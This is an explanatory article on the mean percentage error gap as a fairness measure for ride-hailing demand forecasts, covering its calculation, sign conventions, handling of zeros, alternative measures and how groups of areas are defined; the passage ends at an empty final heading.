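# Signed mean percentage error as a fairness measure for demand forecasts

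## Demand forecasts and why the direction of their errors matters

A short-term demand forecast estimates how many trips people will want from each part of a city over the next few minutes or hours. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and DiDi use these forecasts to position cars before passengers request them. An area may get fewer cars than its residents need if its forecast is too low, and cars may sit idle there if it is too high. The mean percentage error gap, or MPE gap, is used to check whether forecasts underestimate demand more in disadvantaged neighbourhoods than in advantaged ones.

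### From past trips to waiting cars

To forecast demand, an analyst first divides the city into areas and the day into intervals. In *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) used squares one kilometre wide and one-hour intervals for Chicago. Demand is then the number of trips that began in a given square in a given hour. A model learns from months of these counts how the next count depends on the last few and on factors such as the time of day, holidays and rain. The Chicago model used data from the previous six hours to predict demand in the next hour.

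Other forecasts cover much larger areas. *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that DiDi has deployed to predict the number of ride requests in each county. Chinese counties range from hundreds to thousands of square kilometres. The model takes account of rainfall, holidays and special events such as concerts and national examinations. The size of the areas matters for fairness because a large county contains both rich and poor districts, and errors that affect only some of them can't be seen in the county's total.

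Rideshare operators forecast demand because cars take time to move. If they waited for a burst of requests before sending drivers, many of the drivers would arrive after the burst had passed. The textbook chapter *Predicting rideshare demand* describes waiting as the more naive of two approaches to dispatch. In *Forecasting at Uber*, Smyl and Bell (2018), two of the company's forecasters, described the other approach, in which Uber predicts demand by place and time and directs drivers to busy areas before the demand arises.

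Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning*, model the sequence mathematically for a ride-hailing fleet. At each stage the platform counts its idle cars, its cars in motion and the requests still waiting. It forecasts demand in every region and sends some of the idle cars empty towards the regions where it expects the most. The actual requests come in only after that, and the platform has to serve them with whatever cars it has nearby. Passengers it cannot serve wait for a while and then give up. The empty drive costs money and takes the car out of service until it arrives, so a high forecast in one region can leave another region with one car fewer.

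Researchers call this movement of idle cars rebalancing or repositioning. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, warn that it can deepen existing inequities if neither the forecast nor the dispatch rule accounts for equity. The warning is plausible, though how much service an area loses when its forecast is too low depends on the operator's rules and drivers' choices.

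### Errors without a direction

The forecast error for one area in one interval is the actual demand minus the forecast. If people took 8 trips and the forecast was 6, the error is +2. If the forecast was 10, the error is −2. Forecasting for a city produces thousands of these errors a day, so forecasters need to summarize them. The two most familiar methods both start by discarding the sign.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error in trips:

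MAE = average of |actual − forecast|

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual demand before averaging:

MAPE = average of ( |actual − forecast| ÷ actual )

A miss of 2 trips adds the same amount to the MAE wherever it happens. The MAPE divides each miss by the actual demand, so the same 2 trips count as 25% when the demand was 8 and as 2.5% when it was 80. This division is impossible when nobody travelled, so Zheng and colleagues leave those squares and hours out of the MAPE.

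Suppose now that two companies forecast the same neighbourhood for the same four hours.

| Hour | Actual trips | Company A's forecast | Company B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 44 |

Both companies miss by 2 trips in every hour, so both have an MAE of 2, and both have a MAPE of about 24%. Suppose each company sends exactly one car for every trip it forecasts, each car makes one trip an hour, and no other cars are available. Company A then leaves 8 of the 36 riders without a car, while Company B serves all 36 but sends 8 cars that go unused. Residents bear the first error and the second falls mostly on drivers and the company, but MAE and MAPE are the same in both cases.

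Forecasters have long distinguished between accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to the actual figures, and bias, which is whether they are off in one direction on average. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, shows that the more accurate of two forecasts can also be the more biased. In its example, actual demand alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 is wrong by 1 every time, but its errors cancel, so it has no bias. A second forecast rises and falls with demand but is always half a unit too low. It is twice as accurate by MAE, but it is biased. The chapter concludes that the better forecast is the one that leads to better decisions.

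*Error measures* notes that minimising the MAE may lead to systematically biased forecasts, especially where demand is intermittent. Suppose that one trip starts in a quiet neighbourhood every third hour on average, and that nothing in the data indicates which hour it will be. A constant forecast of one third of a trip is right on average and has an MAE of 0.44, while a constant forecast of zero has an MAE of 0.33. A model trained to minimise the MAE will therefore learn to predict no demand there. Training on squared errors avoids this problem, at least if the model captures the pattern of demand well enough.

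Developers train most ride-hailing predictors for accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues observe, even though the effect of an error depends on where the idle cars are. They instead trained a predictor on the results of the dispatch decisions. On data from New York City, this yielded 7.7% to 9.1% more benefit to the business than training the same predictor on squared error. It also yielded more than giving the dispatch policy a perfect forecast, the demand that actually occurred. The most accurate forecast was therefore not the best one for the operator, and there is no reason to assume it would be the best one for any given group of passengers.

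### Errors that keep falling on the same streets

A company's forecast bias in one neighbourhood is easy to spot on its own but much harder to see in a city-wide average. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier studies mostly judged forecasts by average accuracy across the whole study region, and that very little research compared disadvantaged areas with privileged ones.

Suppose a city has ten neighbourhoods, each with 20 trips an hour. Every hour, the forecast is 16 trips in two of the neighbourhoods and 21 in each of the other eight. The city's MAE is 1.6 trips and its MAPE is 8%, which sounds respectable. The citywide average of the signed errors doesn't show the difference between neighbourhoods either, because it is zero when forecasts and demand both total 200 trips.

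The city-wide figures are the same whether the two short neighbourhoods change from hour to hour or stay the same, but the effect on the neighbourhoods is different. If the two change at random, each neighbourhood is on average 4 trips short in one hour out of five and 1 trip over in the other four, so its errors cancel in the long run. If the same two are always short, the forecast misses a fifth of their demand every hour.

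A group fairness measure is a statistic that reveals this kind of pattern. The analyst sorts the areas into two groups by some trait, such as the residents' race or income or the area's access to transport, then calculates the same quantity for each group and compares the results. In their Chicago study, Zheng and colleagues put the squares where more than half of the residents were Black into one group and all the others into a second.

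The choice of quantity determines what the comparison can reveal. Suppose that the two neighbourhoods in the example where the forecast is too low are the city's poorest. Their MAE is 4 trips, against 1 trip elsewhere, so comparing MAEs shows that the forecast is less accurate for them. But their MAE would also be 4 if the forecast were 24 instead of 16, which would probably cause a surplus of cars. Comparing average signed errors distinguishes the two cases, because the poor neighbourhoods' error is +4 with a forecast of 16 and −4 with a forecast of 24, against −1 elsewhere. An earlier proposal for bike-share systems didn't use errors at all and instead compared forecast trips per resident, on the assumption that this number should be equal across regions.

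Comparing errors between groups also fits how dispatch works when cars are scarce. If an operator divides a fixed fleet in proportion to the forecasts, each area's share stays the same when every forecast is 20% too low, but when only some are 20% too low and the rest are correct, the operator sends fewer cars to the underforecast areas and more to the others.

### Where the MPE gap came from

Zheng and colleagues, five researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the MPE gap in 2023 in the *IEEE Open Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems*, together with a neural network and a training method meant to shrink the gap. They objected that MAE and MAPE ignore the direction of errors, although underestimates and overestimates have very different practical consequences. They also objected that earlier research on fairness had counted errors in trips, which could make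 the errors in disadvantaged areas look insignificant. For example, if a downtown square has 200 trips an hour and a forecast of 190, and an outlying square has 4 trips and a forecast of 2, the errors are 10 trips and 2 trips. The downtown error is five times as large, but the forecast missed 5% of the downtown trips and half of the trips in the outlying square.

The second complaint has a close parallel in retail. *Error measures* points out that when a company judges its methods for forecasting sales of many products by MAE, the fast-selling products dominate the result entirely, even if the slow ones are equally important to the company. The usual remedy is to express each error as a share of demand, as MAPE does, but MAPE drops the sign. The mean percentage error (MPE) averages the errors as signed shares of actual demand, whereas an average of plain errors keeps the sign but is measured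 in trips. The MPE gap is the difference in MPE between the two groups. Forecasters had long used the MPE to measure bias, but comparing it between groups of neighbourhoods to test whether a travel forecast is fair was new.

### Which way the sign runs

Error here means actual demand minus forecast demand, as in the work of Zheng and colleagues, so it is positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high. The gap is the disadvantaged group's MPE minus the advantaged group's. A positive gap means the forecast was lower relative to demand in the disadvantaged areas.

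Many forecasters subtract the other way round. *Error measures* defines the error as forecast minus demand, so that a forecast that is too high gets a positive error, which matches everyday intuition. Statistics and machine learning tend to use actual minus forecast, because the actual figure is then the forecast plus the error. An earlier chapter of the same textbook also uses actual minus forecast, because that makes one of its methods easier to explain. Green and Tashman (2008) put the question to the members of the International Institute of Forecasters in *Should We Define Forecast Error as E = F − A or E = A − F?*. They recalled in *Percentage Error* (2009) that the respondents made good arguments for both answers.

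MAE and MAPE are the same whether the error is defined as actual minus forecast or forecast minus actual, but every signed measure, including the MPE gap, changes sign. A published MPE of −20% for a poor district means that forecasts were on average 20% above actual demand under the first definition, and 20% below it under the second. The word "bias" in a table heading doesn't show which definition was used, so a reader who wants to know which district was likely to run short of cars has to find the formula.

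## How signed percentage errors are calculated and averaged

The percentage error (PE) for one area in one time interval is the error as a share of the trips people took there:

PE = (actual − forecast) ÷ actual

A forecast of 6 for 8 actual trips has a PE of +25%, and a forecast of 10 has a PE of −25%. There is more than one way to average these figures into the mean percentage error (MPE), and the choice can change whether the forecasts appear too low or too high overall. The table shows an invented example for five squares of a city in a single hour.

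| Square | Actual trips | Forecast | Error | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1 | +50% |
| B | 4 | 8 | −4 | −100% |
| C | 10 | 8 | +2 | +20% |
| D | 40 | 36 | +4 | +10% |
| E | 0 | 3 | −3 | none |
| Total | 56 | 56 | 0 | |

The forecast was too low in three of the four squares with any ride demand, but the four PEs average −5%, which suggests slight overestimation.

### Areas first, then hours

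Zheng and colleagues take the average in two steps. Within each hour they average the PEs of all areas with demand above 0.1 trips, and then they average the hourly results:

MPE = (1 ÷ T) × sum over hours of [ (1 ÷ n) × sum over areas of (actual − forecast) ÷ actual ]

Here T is the number of hours and n is the number of areas that pass the threshold in a given hour. Because n changes from hour to hour, the two-step average differs from a plain average of all the PEs. Suppose two areas have passengers at 6 a.m., and the forecast is half the actual demand in both. At 8 a.m., eight areas have passengers and every forecast is exact. The hourly averages are 50% and 0%, so the MPE is 25%. A plain average of the ten PEs would be 10%.

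Each square at 6 a.m. therefore has four times the weight of a square at 8 a.m. This is defensible on the ground that every hour of service matters equally, but it gives a great deal of influence to hours when few squares are active. Recalculating a published MPE as a single average over the whole dataset will probably give a different number. If no square passes the threshold in some hour, n is zero and the hour has no average, so the analyst has to skip it.

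### Squares where nobody travelled

Demand in the Chicago data is a whole number of trips, so the threshold of 0.1 removes exactly those hours in which a square had no trips, as it does for the MAPE. Square E in the table is excluded for this reason. Its forecast was three trips, but the MPE would still be −5% if the forecast had been 300.

Zeros are a long-standing problem for percentage errors. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that many standard measures become infinite or undefined on ordinary data, such as the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, which were zero in some months. They proposed dividing errors by the average size of the error made on past data by a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. This works even when demand is zero. Their measure drops the sign, and even with the sign kept, it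 would not express the error as a share of the passengers.

The 2022 guide *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* advises using an error measure that is robust for the data at hand, which would count against any percentage measure where hours with no demand are common. *Error measures* more directly criticizes software that skips the zeros. A company that acts on its forecasts, including one that sends cars, will care a lot whether it prepared for 100 customers or 1,000 when demand turned out to be zero, but skipping those cases assumes that nobody cares what the forecast was.

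The errors that the filter removes are also all overestimates, because a forecast can't be too low when actual demand is zero. The remaining errors therefore lean further towards underestimation than the full set did. The effect is largest in quiet areas, where low counts distort the PE in other ways too.

### A ceiling but no floor

Zheng and colleagues reset any negative forecast to zero, since demand can't be negative. The PE therefore has a maximum of +1, or +100%, which it reaches when the forecast is zero and there was demand, but it has no minimum. A forecast of half the actual demand has a PE of +0.5, a forecast of double has −1, and a forecast of ten times has −9. If a square's forecast is half the demand in one hour and double in the next, its MPE over the two hours is −25%. In the average, one forecast of ten times the demand cancels out nine hours in which the forecast was zero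 and there was demand.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, noted the same limits for the MAPE, where the error is at most 100% for a forecast that is too low but has no upper limit for one that is too high. A forecaster judged by MAPE therefore benefits from forecasting low. *Error measures* illustrates this with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%, but forecasting 2 every time gives 52%. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows a similar effect with stock price forecasts. Methods of combining forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors when their results were always below the mean or median.

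The same lopsidedness affects the MPE differently because the MPE keeps the signs of the errors. Large overestimates pull the average down and may hide a larger number of underestimates, as in square B in the table.

The MAPE penalises negative errors, where the forecast exceeds demand, more heavily than positive ones. If actual demand is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is +33% of demand. If demand is 100 and the forecast is 150, it is −50%. Hyndman and Koehler stated the reverse in 2006, and Hyndman later acknowledged the mistake in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight.

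Hyndman also cites a point that Goodwin and Lawton made in 1999. If actual demand stays fixed at 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both miss by 10%. The PE is therefore symmetric in trips but asymmetric in ratios, and Hyndman thinks that which of these matters depends entirely on the problem. For ride-hailing, there is a good case for measuring errors in trips. When ten people want rides, a forecast of 5 is five cars short and a forecast of 20 is ten cars over, so it seems reasonable to count the second error as twice the first. The asymmetry becomes a problem when errors are averaged, because a few large surpluses can outweigh many shortages elsewhere.

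Changing the denominator doesn't help much. Some forecasters divide by the forecast, which limits the error for high forecasts instead of low ones. The error for a high forecast can't go below −1, the error for a low one can be any positive number, and a forecast of zero makes the division impossible. Others divide by the average of forecast and actual. All errors then lie between −2 and +2, but square E, where actual demand was zero, gets −2 whether its forecast was 3 cars or 300.

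Forecasters still argue about this. In 2025 *Foresight*, the practitioners' journal of the International Institute of Forecasters, ran a special feature on symmetric percentage errors. It opened with a history of the dispute by Hyndman (2025), again titled *Errors on Percentage Errors*. In the same feature, Slawek Smyl proposed another version for sparse data, and Stephan Kolassa called for simulations to find out what any such measure does in different situations.

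### The chance of missing a ride

Zheng and colleagues write that if service exactly follows the forecast, a positive PE for one area and hour can be thought of as the chance that a person who wanted a ride there didn't get one. For example, if 8 people want rides and there are 6 cars, 2 people go without. If all 8 are equally likely to miss out, each has a 25% chance of not getting a ride, which is the PE.

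A positive percentage error (PE) equals the chance of missing a ride in one area and one hour, provided that each car makes one trip and none arrive from neighboring areas. This doesn't hold for negative values. A PE of −100% means there were twice as many cars as passengers, so the chance of missing a ride was zero.

The average can't be interpreted as a passenger's chance of missing a ride, for two reasons. The first is that the MPE gives every area equal weight, while the chance of missing a ride has to be averaged over people. Suppose that one area has 1 passenger and a forecast of 0, while another has 9 passengers and a forecast of 9. The PEs are 100% and 0%, so the MPE is 50%, but only one passenger in ten goes without a car.

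Now suppose that two areas have 10 passengers each, with forecasts of 5 and 15. The PEs are +50% and −50%, so the MPE is zero. Five of the 20 passengers still have no car, because the five spare cars are in the other area. The weights don't cause this problem, since both areas have the same demand. The MPE is zero because the surplus in one area cancels the shortage in the other, but the spare cars could only serve the waiting passengers if they got there in time.

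The same thing can happen within a single area over time. Five spare cars at 9 a.m. don't help people who gave up at 8 a.m. An MPE of +20% for a district therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one in five of its residents' requests failed, even if supply matched the forecast perfectly.

### Pooling the trips

To give every passenger equal weight, an analyst can add up the trips before dividing. The pooled percentage error is

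Pooled percentage error = (total actual − total forecast) ÷ total actual

For the areas with 1 and 9 passengers, the pooled figure is (10 − 9) ÷ 10, or 10%, which is the true share of people without a car. When every area has some demand, the pooled figure equals the average of the PEs weighted by each area's number of trips. Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*, explained this for the unsigned version, total absolute error divided by total demand, and recommended it particularly for intermittent and near-zero demand. Areas with zero demand can be included as long as total demand is above zero, so square E's three unneeded cars now count, and no threshold is necessary.

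Positive and negative errors can still cancel after pooling. The forecasts of 5 and 15 still score zero, and so do the five squares in the table, where actual and forecast trips both total 56. Hydrologists use nearly the same statistic, called relative bias, to compare modelled and observed river flows, and eWater, which develops water-modelling software, notes that it measures the error in total volume, not in timing. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) warn in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, that opposite errors in different regions can cancel in a mean and that an average of separate ratios is not the same as the pooled ratio.

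Pooling also loses the equal weight that the MPE was meant to give each area. In the earlier example, a downtown square had 200 trips and a forecast of 190, while an outlying square had 4 trips and a forecast of 2. The MPE is 27.5%, but the pooled error is 5.9%, close to downtown's own 5%, because the outlying square barely affects it. This is less serious if the analyst pools each group of areas separately, since downtown can then dominate only its own group. But the busiest places in a disadvantaged group will still determine most of that group's score.

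### Counting only the shortages

The unserved share removes the cancellation. For each area and hour, the analyst takes the demand above the forecast, or zero if the forecast was high enough, adds these up and divides by total demand:

Unserved share = sum of (actual − forecast, where positive) ÷ total actual

The unserved share is 10% for the areas with 1 and 9 passengers and 25% for the two areas with 10 each. In the table, squares A, C and D are short by 1, 2 and 4 cars, so the unserved share is 7 ÷ 56, or 12.5%. If supply equals the forecast and cars stay in their own area for the hour, this share is the chance that a randomly picked passenger misses a ride, which the MPE had seemed to measure.

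The formula has a useful relation to the pooled measures. Total absolute error is the sum of shortages and surpluses, and the pooled error is the difference between them, so

Unserved share = ½ × (total absolute error ÷ total actual + pooled percentage error)

In the table, the absolute errors add up to 14 trips, or 25% of demand, so the unserved share is half the sum of 25% and zero, or 12.5%. The unserved share rises with inaccuracy as well as with bias. A forecast that is right on average but wrong by a few trips each hour will have a positive unserved share, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the forecast systematically underestimated demand in an area.

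The unserved share also depends on the size of the areas. If the analyst merges the two areas with 10 passengers each, the new area has 20 trips and a forecast of 20, and the unserved share falls from 25% to zero although nothing has changed for the passengers. The pooled error stays the same however the areas are drawn. Surpluses don't count toward the unserved share, so an operator could get a perfect score by forecasting 100 trips in every square. It would make sense to report the surplus cars, as a share of demand, next to the unserved share.

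### Logarithms of the ratio

A different kind of fix treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor as equal in size. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposed using the logarithm of forecast divided by actual. The logarithm of one half is −0.69 and that of two is +0.69, so forecasts of half and double the actual value give errors equally far from zero. Taking the logarithm of actual divided by forecast instead reverses the sign, which keeps underestimates positive.

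Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, turned this into a bias measure for space weather, the symmetric signed percentage bias. The calculation takes the logarithm for each pair of forecast and actual, finds the median, converts the median's absolute value from a logarithm to a ratio, subtracts 1 and restores the sign. With the sign reversed to match the PE, squares A to D have logarithms of +0.69, −0.69, +0.22 and +0.11. Their median is 0.16, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.18, so the bias is +18%.

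The symmetric bias can differ greatly from the MPE. Morley and colleagues tested a model that predicts the daily dose of high-energy electrons at geosynchronous orbit. Even after they left out one extreme outlier, the MPE was −210.5% in the sign used here, meaning that forecasts were on average about three times the observed values. The symmetric bias was +15.4%, because most forecasts were slightly low and a few very high ones had dominated the MPE.

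The median's robustness to outliers is a drawback for trip forecasts, because an outlying neighbourhood may be the one with the problem, whereas an outlier in satellite data may be only a single bad day. If the forecast is half the demand in a fifth of a group's squares and exact in the rest, the median error is zero despite the underprediction.

Averaging the logarithms would let every square count, but it changes which forecasts are treated as balanced. Tofallis proved that a least-squares regression fitted with the logarithmic measure predicts the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever demand varies. If demand is 1 in one hour and 9 in the next, the geometric mean is 3. A forecast of 3 for both hours has an average logarithm of zero, although following it would provide 6 cars for 10 passengers. Davydenko and Goodwin (2021), in *Assessing Point Forecast Bias Across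 Multiple Time Series*, distinguish mean bias from median bias and advise choosing the bias measure based on what the forecaster optimised.

Zeros are an even bigger problem than they are for the PE, because neither the actual figure nor the forecast can be zero. Morley and colleagues suggest raising any value below the measurement threshold to that threshold, but warn that this may make the forecasts look better than they are where zeros are frequent. Unlike a radiation detector, a count of trips has no natural threshold. For the areas with 1 and 9 passengers and forecasts of 0 and 9, a minimum of one trip gives a bias of zero, which hides the missed passenger, while a minimum of a tenth of a trip gives +216%.

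### The measures side by side

| Measure | Actual 1 and 9, forecast 0 and 9 | Actual 10 and 10, forecast 5 and 15 | Squares A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | +50% | 0% | −5% |
| Pooled percentage error | +10% | 0% | 0% |
| Unserved share | 10% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Symmetric signed percentage bias | undefined | +15% | +18% |

For the five squares, one signed measure indicates that the forecasts were too high, another that they were correct, and the third that they were too low. All three are calculated correctly. They differ because the MPE averages over squares and is sensitive to square B's surplus, the pooled error compares total cars with total passengers, and the symmetric bias describes a typical square among those with demand.

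If the forecast for square B rises from 8 to 12, the MPE drops from −5% to −30% and the pooled error from zero to −7%. The symmetric bias and the unserved share don't change, and the same seven passengers are still without a car. Researchers concerned with those passengers should therefore report the unserved share next to the MPE.

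## How the gap between two groups is defined and read

To calculate the MPE gap, Zheng and colleagues average the PEs in the same two steps as for the MPE, but separately for each group:

MPE gap = (1 ÷ T) × sum over hours of [ (1 ÷ n₀) × sum of PE over disadvantaged areas ] − (1 ÷ T) × sum over hours of [ (1 ÷ n₁) × sum of PE over advantaged areas ]

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of disadvantaged and advantaged areas with any demand in a given hour. If the disadvantaged areas have an MPE of +0.15 and the advantaged areas +0.05, the gap is +0.10, or 10 percentage points.

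The number of squares with passengers varies independently in the two groups. If only two disadvantaged squares have passengers at 6 a.m., each counts for half of that group's average for the hour, while a square in the other group may count for a fiftieth. If no disadvantaged square has passengers in a given hour, it seems best to drop that hour from both groups, because otherwise their averages cover different times of day.

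*Predicting Ride-Hailing Demand with Consideration of Social Equity* (2024), a study of Chengdu, uses a simpler formula that takes a plain average of all the percentage errors in each group. It sets no demand threshold, so the result is undefined if any area has an hour without orders.

### Sorting areas into groups

The analyst first has to pick a trait that defines the groups. Zheng and colleagues used the race and income of residents. The Chengdu study used a trait of the place: the number of shops, restaurants and other points of interest within a 30-minute drive of an area's centre. A wealthy suburb with few such places in reach is disadvantaged by access but not by income, so the same forecast can have different gaps depending on the trait. The Chengdu study also suggests income, house prices and the number of elderly residents as traits for future work.

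An area's demand is the number of trips that start there. Many people who call a car outside a hospital or an office live somewhere else, so the traits of an area's residents may not describe its riders. A gap by race therefore compares Black neighbourhoods with other neighbourhoods, which is not quite the same as comparing Black riders with other riders.

In Chicago, the cut-off between groups was 50% Black residents for race and 25% low-income residents for income. In Chengdu, it was the mean level of access, which put 102 areas in the advantaged, high-access group and 60 in the disadvantaged, low-access group. Using the median would have moved 21 areas from the high-access group to the low-access group, leaving 81 in each.

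The cut-off used to define the disadvantaged group can change the gap substantially. In an invented example, six squares have 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% low-income residents. The forecasts are exact in the first four and 30% too low in the last two. The gap is 30 percentage points with a cut-off at 50%, but falls to 15 points with a cut-off at 25%, because two squares with exact forecasts join the disadvantaged group.

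Neither cut-off is wrong, but an analyst who has already seen the errors could choose the one that gives the more convenient result. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about audits of decisions such as credit and insurance, and calls for regulators to declare the standard of comparison before anyone examines the outcomes. Reporting the gap at several cut-offs would also help.

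The results can also depend on how the analyst divides the map into areas, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. In *Spatial Fairness*, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) describe two forms of it. Results can change when the analyst merges small areas into larger ones, or moves the boundaries while keeping the areas the same size. Suppose one square has 2 trips and a forecast of 1, and its neighbour has 8 trips and a forecast of 9. Their PEs are +50% and −12.5%, which average about +19%. Merged into one area, they have 10 trips and a forecast of 10, so the PE is zero. Saxena and colleagues advise calculating fairness measures under several plausible zonings and reporting how much the results vary.

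Finally, because the MPE weights areas equally, the gap describes places, and a sparsely populated square counts as much as a crowded one.

Guo and colleagues used a measure based on the variance of the percentage errors across all areas, which doesn't require a trait or cut-off to define groups. However, it can't show who is worse off, because the variance would stay the same if the rich and poor halves of a city swapped errors.

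### Mixed areas with a single label

Most areas have residents of both groups, but each area gets only one group label when the MPE gap is calculated. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), a study of taxi and bike demand in New York City, gives the example of a grid cell where 45% of the people belong to the disadvantaged group. The cell is labeled advantaged, so those residents are not counted in the disadvantaged group.

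The study therefore used two measures that Yan and Howe had proposed for bike-share forecasts. One labels each cell by its majority. The other lets every cell count towards both groups, in proportion to how many members of each live there. Both compare forecast trips per resident, but the same weighting works for percentage errors:

MPE for disadvantaged residents = sum of (disadvantaged residents × PE) ÷ total disadvantaged residents

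The advantaged residents' MPE has the same form.

Suppose two cells have 1,000 residents each. In one, 55% are disadvantaged and the forecast is 20% too low. In the other, 45% are disadvantaged and the forecast is exact. If each cell is labeled by its majority group, the gap in MPE is 20 points. But both cells have a similar mix of the two groups, so weighting by residents gives a gap of only 2 points, with an MPE of 11% for disadvantaged people and 9% for advantaged people.

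Labeling each cell by its majority group can also hide a gap. For example, a region might have three cells with equal populations. The first is 60% disadvantaged and its forecast is 10% too low, the second is 45% disadvantaged and its forecast is 20% too low, and the third has no disadvantaged residents and an exact forecast. Only the first cell is labeled disadvantaged. Its MPE is 10%, and the other two average 10%, so the gap is zero. Weighting each cell's MPE by the number of residents from each group gives a gap of 6.6 percentage points, because many disadvantaged people live in the second cell, which has the worst forecast.

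A single race label for each area loses less information the more segregated the city is. Most of the northern part of the Chicago study area is less than 13% Black and most of the southern part is more than 88% Black, so the label loses little there. It could lose a great deal in a more mixed city. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026), a study of bike-share stations, uses both the labelled and the weighted measure, which seems sensible for the MPE gap as well.

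Weighting assumes that an error in a cell affects all its residents equally. If the poorer residents live at the far end of the cell, where cars rarely wait, neither version will show that the error affects them differently. Detecting that difference would require records of who asked for a ride.

### Equal gaps with different meanings

Even after the groups are chosen, the gap alone doesn't show each group's mean error. The invented cases below show how different situations can produce the same gap. For simplicity, every area in a group has the same PE.

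| Case | Disadvantaged MPE | Advantaged MPE | MPE gap | Forecast per 100 actual trips (disadvantaged, advantaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only disadvantaged areas underestimated | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 90, 100 |
| Both underestimated, unequally | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 70, 80 |
| Only advantaged areas overestimated | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 100, 110 |
| Both underestimated equally | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 80, 80 |
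| Only advantaged areas underestimated | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 100, 90 |

Suppose the operator sends one car for every forecast trip. The first three cases have the same gap, but 10 of every 100 passengers in disadvantaged areas go without a car in the first, 30 in the second and none in the third. When the forecast underestimates demand in both groups equally, 20 go without, although the gap is zero. Ranking these forecasts by gap would therefore put the equal shortage ahead of the third case, where nobody goes without a car.

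The first three cases are much more alike when the fleet is fixed. Suppose each group wants 100 trips and the operator divides 200 cars in proportion to the forecasts. The disadvantaged areas get about 95 cars in the first case, 93 in the second and 95 in the third, compared with 100 when both groups are underestimated equally. The gap is therefore most informative when the two groups compete for the same cars, and the group MPEs matter more when the operator can add or withdraw cars. Since a reader seldom knows which situation applies, a study should report both group MPEs beside the gap.

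The reported gap must also keep its sign. Zheng and colleagues and the Chengdu study both aim for an absolute gap as close to zero as possible, which is a sensible target because a forecast that favours either group is unequal. But a reported absolute gap of 0.10 could come from the first row of the table or the last, and a different group is disadvantaged in each. If a change to the model moved the gap from +0.10 to −0.10, the absolute gap would not show it.

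Statisticians have long compared a signed percentage error between groups in the census. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), a follow-up survey found a net undercount of 3.30% for Black people and 4.99% for Hispanic people, and a net overcount of 1.64% for non-Hispanic white people. The national error was 0.24%, not statistically different from zero. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) gives the differences from the white rate as 4.94 percentage points for Black people and 6.63 for Hispanic people. It treats these differences as more worrying than the national error because governments use census counts to divide fixed totals, such as seats in Congress, much as an operator divides a fixed fleet. The Bureau subtracts in the opposite order, so its undercounts are negative. Its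 rates also compare total counts with total populations, so they are closer to a pooled percentage error than to an MPE.

### How close the gap comes to equalized odds

Zheng and colleagues connect the MPE gap to equalized odds, a fairness condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro set out in 2016. A prediction satisfies it if, among cases with the same true outcome, the prediction is statistically independent of the group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means both groups have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. Three of the five researchers on Zheng's team had already used gaps in these rates in *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks* (2021). They tested, for example, whether a model failed to identify frequent rideshare users more often in one group than in another.

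Equalized odds is a demanding condition for trip counts. Among all the hours and squares in which exactly 10 people wanted a ride, the forecasts for disadvantaged squares must have the same distribution as those for advantaged squares, and the same must hold at every other level of demand. A zero MPE gap requires only that the two groups' average percentage errors match.

Suppose every square has 10 trips every hour. The forecast for advantaged squares is always 10. For disadvantaged squares, it is 5 in half of the hours and 15 in the other half. Both groups have an MPE of zero, so the gap is zero. But equalized odds fails badly, because anyone who saw a forecast could tell which group the square belonged to. If cars follow the forecast and can't wait for the next hour, a quarter of the passengers in disadvantaged squares miss a ride, while nobody in advantaged squares does.

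Equal MPE is in this sense a weaker condition than equalized odds, but equalized odds guarantees a zero gap only if the two groups have the same mix of busy and quiet squares. Suppose that, in both groups, the forecast is 1 trip wherever actual demand is 2 and 10 trips wherever it is 10. Equalized odds then holds exactly. Each group has five squares. In every hour, four of the disadvantaged squares have 2 trips and one has 10, while four of the advantaged squares have 10 trips and one has 2. The MPE is +40% for the disadvantaged group and +10% for the advantaged group, a gap of 30 points.

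So neither a zero gap nor equalized odds implies the other. In the last example the gap is arguably the better guide, because disadvantaged squares have worse forecasts on average, even though the model treats equal demand equally. A zero gap also doesn't establish the informal version of equalized odds that Zheng and colleagues give, that everyone who wants a ride should have the same chance of having that demand reflected in the forecast. Comparing the two groups' unserved shares comes closer to testing that.

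### A version without a cut-off

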